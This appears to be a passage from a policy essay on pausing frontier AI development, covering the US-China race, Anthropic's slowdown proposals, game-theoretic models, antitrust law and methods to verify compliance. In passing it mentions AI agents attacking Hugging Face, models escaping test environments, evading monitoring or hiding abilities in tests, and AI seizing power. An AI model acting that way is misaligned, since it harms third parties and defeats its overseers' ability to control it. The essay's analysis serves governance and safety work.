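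Ding argues that Anthropic's broad language on distillation could hurt American AI developers, and that Anthropic is a poor messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Neither point shows that the copying is unimportant. His remaining objection is that a large American lead might not make AI safer, which depends on how rivals behave in a race.

Part of the dispute is about what it means to lead. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, points out in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) that America could have the best model for mathematics while China had AI in more factories, schools and vehicles. A lead matters militarily if it lets one side do something that the other can't defend against, and a high leaderboard rank doesn't show that it does. Some critics of a slowdown use another measure. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy,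 2026) says that China already leads in open-weight models, and that people had downloaded one Chinese model, Qwen, three billion times in six months. By that measure, a pause in frontier training would set America back much less than rules that discouraged companies from releasing open models.

### If one company stops

An American company that paused alone would lose its position much faster than the United States would. On Epoch AI's index, the best models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 scored about 154, 152 and 150. The companies released these models within a month of one another, and the differences between the scores were within the margins of error. Even if the four-point gap between first and third was real, it amounted to only about three and a half months of progress. A careful company that stopped for six months would almost certainly fall behind.

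It is harder to show that the company's rivals would be more dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but Anthropic has had milder incidents of the same kind. Outsiders have no reliable way to measure how likely each company is to lose control of its models, and people who work at a company may overestimate how careful it is.

In Amodei's account, a careful developer reduces the risk from everyone's AI as well as its own. Other companies copy its safety techniques and practices through the Race to the Top, the public learns from its analyses of the risks, and it may build AI that helps defend against careless or malicious AI. Amodei thinks the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so a company could fall back a little without losing all the influence that justified building AI.

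Such a company lowers the total risk by dropping out only if the remaining companies become safe enough to make up for its absence. Suppose three companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful one wins and 30% if either of the others does, so the overall risk is about 27%. If the careful company drops out and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 30%. But if its departure eases the pressure on the other two, and they slow down enough to reduce their risk to 25%, the overall risk also falls to 25%, which is lower than if the careful company had stayed.

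It is difficult to measure whether a careful company makes its competitors safer by example or more dangerous by competing with them, because nobody can observe the industry without that company. Its leaders also have a commercial reason to believe it makes them safer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown.

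### Spending part of a lead

How much of a lead a unilateral pause gives up depends on how long the pause lasts. A permanent stop would eventually give up any lead, but a short one, like the Surgical Pause, need not give up all of it. With China seven months behind, a three-month pause would leave the United States four months ahead.

Amodei makes the same distinction. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. By that standard, the United States could safely use up some of its lead. Anthropic wants a lead of 12–24 months partly to give democracies time to set rules for AI, and they would gain very little time from a lead that nobody was willing to use.

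The lead is too uncertain for the United States to use all of it on a pause. An American government that believed it was nine months ahead and paused for eight would fall behind if the true figure was six. The estimate could be wrong because some of the best models may be secret, and the lead could shrink during the pause if a Chinese company found a better training method or stole an American model. But uncertainty about whether the lead is six months or nine is no reason to reject a two-month pause.

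Ordinary safety rules would reduce America's lead far less than even a short pause. Alexander estimated that a company would spend about $25 million testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, while training the model might cost $25–75 billion. People at AI companies told him that delays and added complexity would raise the full cost of the rules to around 1% of the cost of training. He allowed another 1% for the next set of rules, such as outside audits. If America could otherwise train a model with ten times as much compute as China's best, it could still use about 9.8 times as much under both sets of rules.

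Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the loss from testing and audits is three to six days. A six-month pause would lose roughly 30–60 times as much time. His estimate is therefore good evidence against the claim that testing and audits would lose the race, but it doesn't show that America could pause for long and stay ahead.

On these figures, chip sales matter much more than safety rules. Letting American companies sell advanced chips to China would cut America's advantage in new compute from between 10 and 31 times to about two times. Alexander thinks anyone who opposes safety rules because of China should care far more about those sales.

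### What kind of race is it?

A payoff table helps explain why some people would pause if others probably would too, while some would keep racing. Suppose the United States and China each choose once whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the United States, and China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China pauses | China races |
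|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

This game is a stag hunt. If q is the chance that China pauses, then pausing is worth 4q to the United States and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Pausing is better when 4q > 2 + q, so q must be above two thirds.

Now suppose that racing while China pauses is worth 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3q, which is more than the 4q from pausing for every possible q, so the United States should race even if China is certain to pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a mutual pause would last only if inspections or penalties made cheating unattractive.

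The difference between 3 and 5, like the temptation to break MIRI's treaty, depends largely on whether the winner could control its AI. If winning is worth 6 with control and 0 without it, a 50% chance of keeping control makes racing alone worth 3, and an 83% chance makes it worth 5. The game changes when the chance passes two thirds. Two governments could share every other view, including of what their rival wants, and still need very different kinds of agreement because only one expects alignment to work.

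In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the first table is the right one. The case for racing usually assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A country about to lose might start a war, the winner might lose control of its AI, and a government that kept control would have enough power to threaten its own democracy. They conclude that countries face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, and that cooperation is achievable.

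Somebody who accepts the military premise but expects alignment to work can reject that conclusion. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, so he would presumably put a high value on winning. Bauschard accuses him of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. Amodei largely answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks". His answer is less reassuring about an American victory, which would also depend on those companies succeeding in preventing the risks.

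The table also shows why the length of a pause matters. The 0 for pausing alone assumes that the United States loses its whole lead by going first. A shorter pause that used only part of the lead, and in which the United States improved its security, might be worth 1. Pausing would then be better than racing if China's chance of joining was above 50%. If pausing alone was worth 2, the same as a mutual race, any chance of China joining would make pausing better.

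### Leads, hostility and sabotage

Countries in a race also have options between a pause and full speed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that decide how much safety to give up to win.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI avoids disaster with probability equal to the winning team's s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

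Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by an amount d. To win, the follower must reduce its safety level to just below s − d, which also becomes its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will therefore give up the race as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, or s ≤ d/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of d/e, where d is its lead and e is the level of enmity, or full safety if d is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), its safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving enmity would lower the chance of disaster to 60%.

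This supports Anthropic's claim that a close race is dangerous, but it also supports Ding's worry about how America would get its lead. Ding thinks tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on AI safety. If they doubled America's lead and also doubled the enmity between the two countries, the leader would be no safer than before. (Enmity can't exceed 1 in the model, so this could happen only if it started at 0.5 or less.)

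Ding cites another result from the paper, for the case where each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams then makes the race more dangerous if capability matters little compared with risk-taking, but can make it safer if capability matters a lot. Because this result is about the number of teams, it does little to show that a large lead is unsafe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. A country that publishes its progress to build trust could therefore encourage a close rival to take more risks, unless the two have also agreed to slow down.

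A rival that is losing can also attack the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose basing deterrence on that threat, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain control over the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalating if necessary to strikes on data centres. Each state would know this and so hold back.

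Such a threat could turn the prisoner's dilemma above back into a stag hunt. If racing alone is worth 5 when it succeeds and 1 when a rival sabotages it, a 50% chance of sabotage reduces its average value to 3. The United States would then prefer to pause if China was likely enough to pause too.

The proposal is more convincing as an explanation of why states might hesitate than as a way to keep the peace. A government would have to know how far its rival has got, act before it is too late and hope that the rival doesn't treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. Recursive self-improvement would leave less time for each decision. A country might also attack a project that was never going to succeed.

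The threat of Chinese action is a problem for Anthropic's preferred future too. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the companies' work before their advantage became permanent. A two-year lead would give the United States more time for safety research, but it could also convince China that it had to act soon.

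### American companies and antitrust law

Coordination among American companies would solve part of the problem without China's cooperation. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all spent the same two months on safety, none would lose ground to the others, and the United States would lose only part of its lead over China. However, antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

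Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. On 18 September, six days after his essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

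Publicly agreeing with an essay is not the same as agreeing to restrict competition, which is a problem for the subscribers' case. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must do more than allege that competitors behaved alike. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition among them. Much of what the company heads wrote in September was a request of that kind.

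An actual agreement to delay models would be much riskier legally, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding among engineers because price competition would endanger the public. A court might view an agreement about AI testing more favorably than one about prices, but a joint limit on how quickly companies improve their products would come close to what antitrust law is meant to prevent.

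Even a conditional commitment to pause could cause antitrust trouble. The Federal Trade Commission has treated some invitations to collude as unlawful even when the competitor never accepted. In 2006 it brought such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, over remarks its chief executive made on a conference call with analysts. A company that promises to pause if its rivals do makes a similar kind of offer, though for a very different reason.

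A waiver would reduce these risks, but it could also protect an agreement that mainly benefited the companies. The leading firms might use a slowdown to keep newcomers out or to spend less on improving their products. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its November question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

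A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Amodei's proposed legislation would do this for the United States. Until Congress passes such a law, the legally safest way for a company to slow down is to decide alone, but that is also when it risks losing the most ground to its rivals.

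## Could compliance with a pause be checked?

How easily a pause could be checked depends on what it forbids. Inspectors could probably catch a very large training run today, provided governments let them into data centres and protected people who reported cheating. They would find it much harder to tell what the chips in a legitimate data centre were doing, and hardest to catch a small team looking for ways to train models with less compute.

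Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They concluded from the literature and 18 expert interviews that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. But engineers have yet to build many of the necessary technologies, or to test them against a state determined to cheat.

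### Why inspectors would count chips

Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms fit on a few hard drives, but a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, so inspectors could use their sales records to decide where to look first.

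Large numbers of chips also use a lot of electricity. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Electricity use would be a poor measure by itself, because factories and homes use electricity too.

An agreement that sets a compute threshold also has to specify which chips count towards it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, covers specialised AI chips but does not settle whether somebody could break the rules with consumer graphics cards.

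Take a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but in training a company might get only 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Each chip then performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so

number of chips × number of days = 10²⁶ / (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million.

A company with 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in 29 days. With 10,000 it would need about nine and a half months, and with 1,000 about eight years. Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast, so 100,000 of those would take about 13 days.

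### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues imagine that companies and governments declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. The inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The chips really did the work that their owners declared.
- That work was within the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

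Someone who wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a rational cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the regime as a whole would have about a 30% chance of catching the violation. Better checks on declarations would not raise that chance.

### Registering chips

A chip register would record each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could pick chips at random from the register and visit the listed addresses to check that they were there. If an owner had moved 10% of its chips to a secret site, a random check of 30 of the owner's chips would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.

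The main gap would be chips sold before the register began. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.5–2 million in 2024. If inspectors failed to trace 1% of two million chips, the missing 20,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than five months.

Smuggling shows that this worry is realistic. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth $2.5 billion. If chips at $30,000 each made up half of that value, there were about 40,000 of them, enough to reach the threshold in about ten weeks.

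No international register exists yet, but governments could test parts of one while enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspections as an established method and video inspections as relatively established. A newer idea is to ask owners at short notice to send back particular chips, which they could not do if they had passed them on to a smuggler. Problems found in these tests would be much easier to fix before a treaty depended on the same methods.

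### Declarations and inspections

Declarations don't catch cheats by themselves, but they force a cheat either to admit to prohibited work or to make a false statement that inspectors could disprove. Governments may worry that a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

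Inspectors could start visiting declared sites soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now. It cites a 2024 review by Wasil and colleagues, which found that inspections needed some more research but no fundamental breakthrough. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work at nuclear sites. It inspects buildings during construction to check for hidden rooms, and uses cameras that show if they have been tampered with.

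An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and check that none are missing. But a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Visits also take a lot of labour and leave the chips unchecked in between. The most demanding audit would combine surprise visits, continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips, but its proponents say it isn't yet feasible.

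### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can photograph large data centres being built, and infrared images can show the heat they give off once running. Analysts can also look for unexplained demand on the electricity grid. Governments already have these tools, and there are few enough sites to check. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the world had about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts.

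A government could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for well over 100,000 H100s. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same training run needs less power over time. A developer could also divide the work among many smaller sites, none of which would look unusual from above.

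Data centres could also be built underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build them underwater at the scale of frontier training, and that researchers had not seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect. Few companies have experience with underwater data centres. A government that hired one would avoid satellites, but more people would then be able to expose the project. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement to other methods because they are easy to evade, although doing so takes money and accomplices.

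### Records of what the chips did

If a pause lets companies keep running their existing models, inspectors would need evidence of what each data centre was computing, as well as a count of its chips. They would also need a way to get that evidence without learning trade secrets or stealing model weights.

Some of that evidence could come from the chips. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of every job, showing which code and data produced which model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, would let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights, while preventing the model's owner from seeing or changing the test. The UK AI Security Institute has tried out tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy nonprofit.

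That trial involved parties who wanted it to work. Today's chips are probably too easy to hack for checks on a hostile government. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips made in each other's countries. Manufacturers often can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

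Baker and colleagues think separate monitoring devices would avoid the worst of these problems, because both sides could jointly design them to be secure and attach them to existing chips. One type would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Another would measure power use to check whether the declared jobs accounted for all the work the chips appeared to be doing.

Inspectors could also repeat small parts of a training run to check that the owner described it truthfully. Shavit developed this approach for AI agreements in 2023. Suppose a company divides a run into 10,000 segments and lies about 5% of them. If inspectors repeat 60 segments chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one false one, and they use 0.6% of the original run's compute. The company may still be able to fabricate segments that pass, so the inspectors would need further tests.

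The inspectors would run their checks on computers that both sides trusted. They would supply and operate the machines in an inner room, while the company controlled the outer room and everything that left it. The company might allow out only the word "pass" or "fail".

All these outside measurements are imprecise. If power readings could be wrong by 5%, the owner of 100,000 H100s could secretly use 5,000 of them. Those would take 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, long enough that other methods might detect their use. But they would reach 10²⁴, the limit for new models in MIRI's draft treaty, in six days.

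None of this equipment is ready for an international agreement. Close monitoring might require millions of devices, one for every chip, and the best network monitors would need changes to the hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the built-in features and the separate devices until the technology improves substantially.

### Whistleblowers and spies

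People could report violations much sooner than new hardware could detect them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a banned project, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them reported it.

A government would try to involve fewer people, choose loyal ones and watch them closely. With a team of 20, the same calculation gives only 18%. The chance that one person speaks up also depends on how much others know and fear, so the figures could be too high for a secretive state. To make reporting safer, Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards and regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, with questions narrow enough to protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also use the meetings to look for inconsistencies in employees' accounts.

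Spies can gather evidence of violations without the other government's permission. National intelligence agencies have often discovered nuclear violations before the International Atomic Energy Agency did, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that human sources of all kinds could be used to monitor AI within a year. But evidence from spies is harder to share, because a government that publishes it may expose its source.

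These methods also strengthen the technical ones, because someone who tampers with a sensor or builds a secret data centre needs help from people who could report it. But AI is reducing the number of people a developer needs. Claude models already write most of Anthropic's code, so a future violation might involve only a handful of researchers, plus the people who run the data centre. Baker and colleagues mention that developers could train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations too, although whoever ran a secret project would try to remove that training.

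### When a banned model needs less compute

Every method that depends on large clusters becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need a sixth as many in one year and a 36th as many in two.

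The table below gives the H100s needed to train that model in 90 days, and the power they would use.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 42 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 1.2 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 MW |

Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months. After two years, this project would be too small for those methods. After a little more than four years, it would need only 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep without registering it.

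A pause might slow these improvements, because developers find many of them by running experiments on large clusters, which an agreement could restrict. At the threefold annual improvement assumed in MIRI's draft, the model would still need about 3,600 H100s after two years and 1,200 after three. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

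Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably can't prevent people from obtaining AI of a given ability indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to control the newest models while people develop defenses against them. If those defenses took too long to develop, governments could gain time by limiting chip production and expensive experiments, though at a high cost.

### Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs

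In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that frontier models already needed less compute than outsiders had thought. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. Some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier.

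A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes McCandlish as saying that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is unusually efficient.

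Baker and colleagues' methods can still work at the lower threshold, since a 90-day run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 H100s. But in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks objected that a bill with that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point that coverage would grow over time, because more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations as chips get cheaper. A fixed threshold therefore ends up covering too many companies as well as too few dangerous models.

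backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. One example was Plan A, the proposal by Kokotajlo's group, which would publish advances in training methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute, unmonitored clusters become a threat sooner.

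Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on which models are dangerous. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, but now thought 25,000 more likely. At a sixfold annual improvement, halving the estimate puts the world about five months further down the table than Nesov had thought. That makes inspection harder, but 25,000 H100s still use about 33 megawatts.

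It is perhaps more worrying that outsiders had to guess. Negotiators can't set a sensible threshold without knowing how much compute the best methods need, and companies keep this secret for commercial reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures would put the company at some competitive disadvantage.

### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic has allowed inside the company, could supply some of this information. With an employee's access, they could see how efficient a company's training had become and whether it was using a new model to help build the next one, neither of which can be learned from counting chips. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has called for similar steps across the industry.

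Evaluators are well suited to checking promises like Anthropic's 14-day wait. They could read the training schedule, talk to researchers and see which models those researchers were using. They could also notice a model escaping from a test environment sooner than an outside agency that relied on the company's reports.

However, a company could hide a secret project from evaluators, as it can from some of its own employees. Evaluators also can't monitor companies that haven't admitted them. So they can help enforce a pause at known frontier developers, but inspectors would still have to search for hidden clusters.

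Using evaluators across borders would be harder. An American evaluator with an employee's access to DeepSeek would learn its training methods and perhaps find ways to steal its models, and a Chinese evaluator at OpenAI would pose the same problem. Each country could appoint evaluators to its own companies and share only their findings, but the other country would then have to trust them. Tests on computers secured by both countries could confirm some of the findings.

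### Limits based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should measure their models directly by comparing their perplexity, and use it to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A lower score means better predictions.

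Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the company kept out of training. If this is a natural logarithm, as is usual, the model gave the correct next fragment of text an average probability of about 37% (a geometric mean). OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to an average probability of about 47%. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not go below an agreed loss until they were good enough at monitoring what their AI does.

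A perplexity limit has a big advantage over counting compute. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a sixth of the operations, a compute threshold misses the new model but a perplexity limit still applies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that an employee of the AI evaluation group METR, speaking personally, considered perplexity a much better guide than compute for this reason.

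Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as the measure. The most basic is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on the index to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the lower-scoring model first.

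OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's level might have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model, but would have barely affected most of the progress over that period.

Kaplan also worries that a company under a perplexity limit could alter its training to raise its model's loss without making the model weaker. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

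Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress a perplexity limit would prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, which would be a substantial slowdown but far from a pause. Ivanov doubts that the result applies straightforwardly to those companies, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

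Perplexity scores are also hard to compare, because each company tests its models on its own code and models divide text into fragments in different ways. A shared test could fix much of this, and inspectors could run it on mutually trusted computers without anyone having to reveal a model's weights. At present, companies would be scoring themselves. The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, named no outside verifier in the essay where they backed such limits.

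Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to define in a treaty, and a model that can evade monitoring might also be able to hide its abilities in a test. Inspectors also can't test a model they don't know about, so any limit on capability still depends on finding the chips.

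### Which kinds of pause could inspectors check?

A pause by a single company is the easiest to check. If Anthropic says it will not pretrain a new model until January, evaluators who already work there can confirm it without new technology or a foreign government's consent.

Governments could start checking compliance with a short halt to the largest training runs through inspections, intelligence and protected whistleblowers. Secretly carrying out a training run of 10²⁶ operations would be a big, risky project for a government that had only a few months to build and staff the site. Checks would be weaker at known data centres, where companies could train a banned model while claiming to serve customers.

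The surest way to prevent that today is to turn the chips off. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, if inspectors can't get enough assurance by other means, the owner must power down the chips and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. A severe pause is therefore easier to check than a moderate one, but it would interrupt services people use, and governments would be less willing to accept it.

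Checking a pause that left those services running would probably take years of work, because someone has to develop monitoring devices that both sides trust and install them in data centres around the world. Reinforcement learning makes checking harder because much of it consists of having a model attempt tasks, which may look like ordinary use from outside. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would need all this and an agreed way to measure how much AI contributes to research. Companies could begin with evaluators and internal records, but it would be hard to show a rival government that they were keeping to the limit.

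Some restrictions may never be checkable. Inspectors can't enforce a fixed, permanent cap on AI ability once a small office has enough chips to exceed it. A ban on research into better training methods would delay this but would also be hard to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including ways to find covert projects, monitor high-risk organisations and check how declared chips are used. They are most likely to work against large organisations running large experiments. Inspectors would have very little to find if a few researchers worked out a more efficient method on paper and tested it on a handful of chips.

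## Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Washington and Beijing probably won't agree to a pause soon. In September 2026 both governments turned down calls to slow AI development, and neither has since promised to limit it. They have agreed to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other about serious accidents. To agree on a pause, they would also have to settle which country stays ahead while it lasts.

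### What Chinese officials have said

Beijing's first response to Amodei's call for pacing was hostile. On 14 September, two days after his essay appeared, the state-run Global Times carried a statement in which the commerce ministry treated the essay as part of an American bid for dominance. Stan pointed out that the ministry responded to a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

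The newspaper also gathered comments from three researchers, who complained that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at the same time. Xiang Ligang said he was openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If officials in Beijing think the same way, they will see any proposal from Anthropic as an American one.

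The complaint about containment is partly fair. Amodei combined the two because chip controls would give American companies more room to slow down, but a Chinese official could easily read the combination as a request that China stay behind.

Beijing responded much more mildly to Amodei's December post about a global pause. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for broad consensus and better measures to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to The News International. She neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

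Beijing may object more to chip controls than to slowing AI development. The evidence is thin, because diplomats tend to be more polite than trade officials, and Amodei was still recommending export controls in December.

Mao's preference for broad consensus fits earlier Chinese policy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. His proposal is closer to PauseAI's plan for a treaty among all UN members than to MIRI's plan to begin with two countries. If China insisted on broad agreement first, a pause would take much longer to negotiate. But China has been willing to deal with Washington alone on smaller AI questions.

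Chinese officials and scientists have also written about loss of control in their own documents. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risk that future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize power from people. The second edition, published a year later, includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

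Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and several colleagues joined Western researchers in stating that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Such a rule would prohibit the most dangerous form of recursive self-improvement.

None of these documents stops a Chinese company from training a stronger model. The framework is guidance, and the scientists were speaking for themselves. Still, Chinese negotiators would already be familiar with the idea that people could lose control of AI.

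Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, as Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reported. But a government can want AI under control without wanting it to advance more slowly. According to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), both presidents had rebuffed the American AI industry's calls to slow down.

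### What Trump has said

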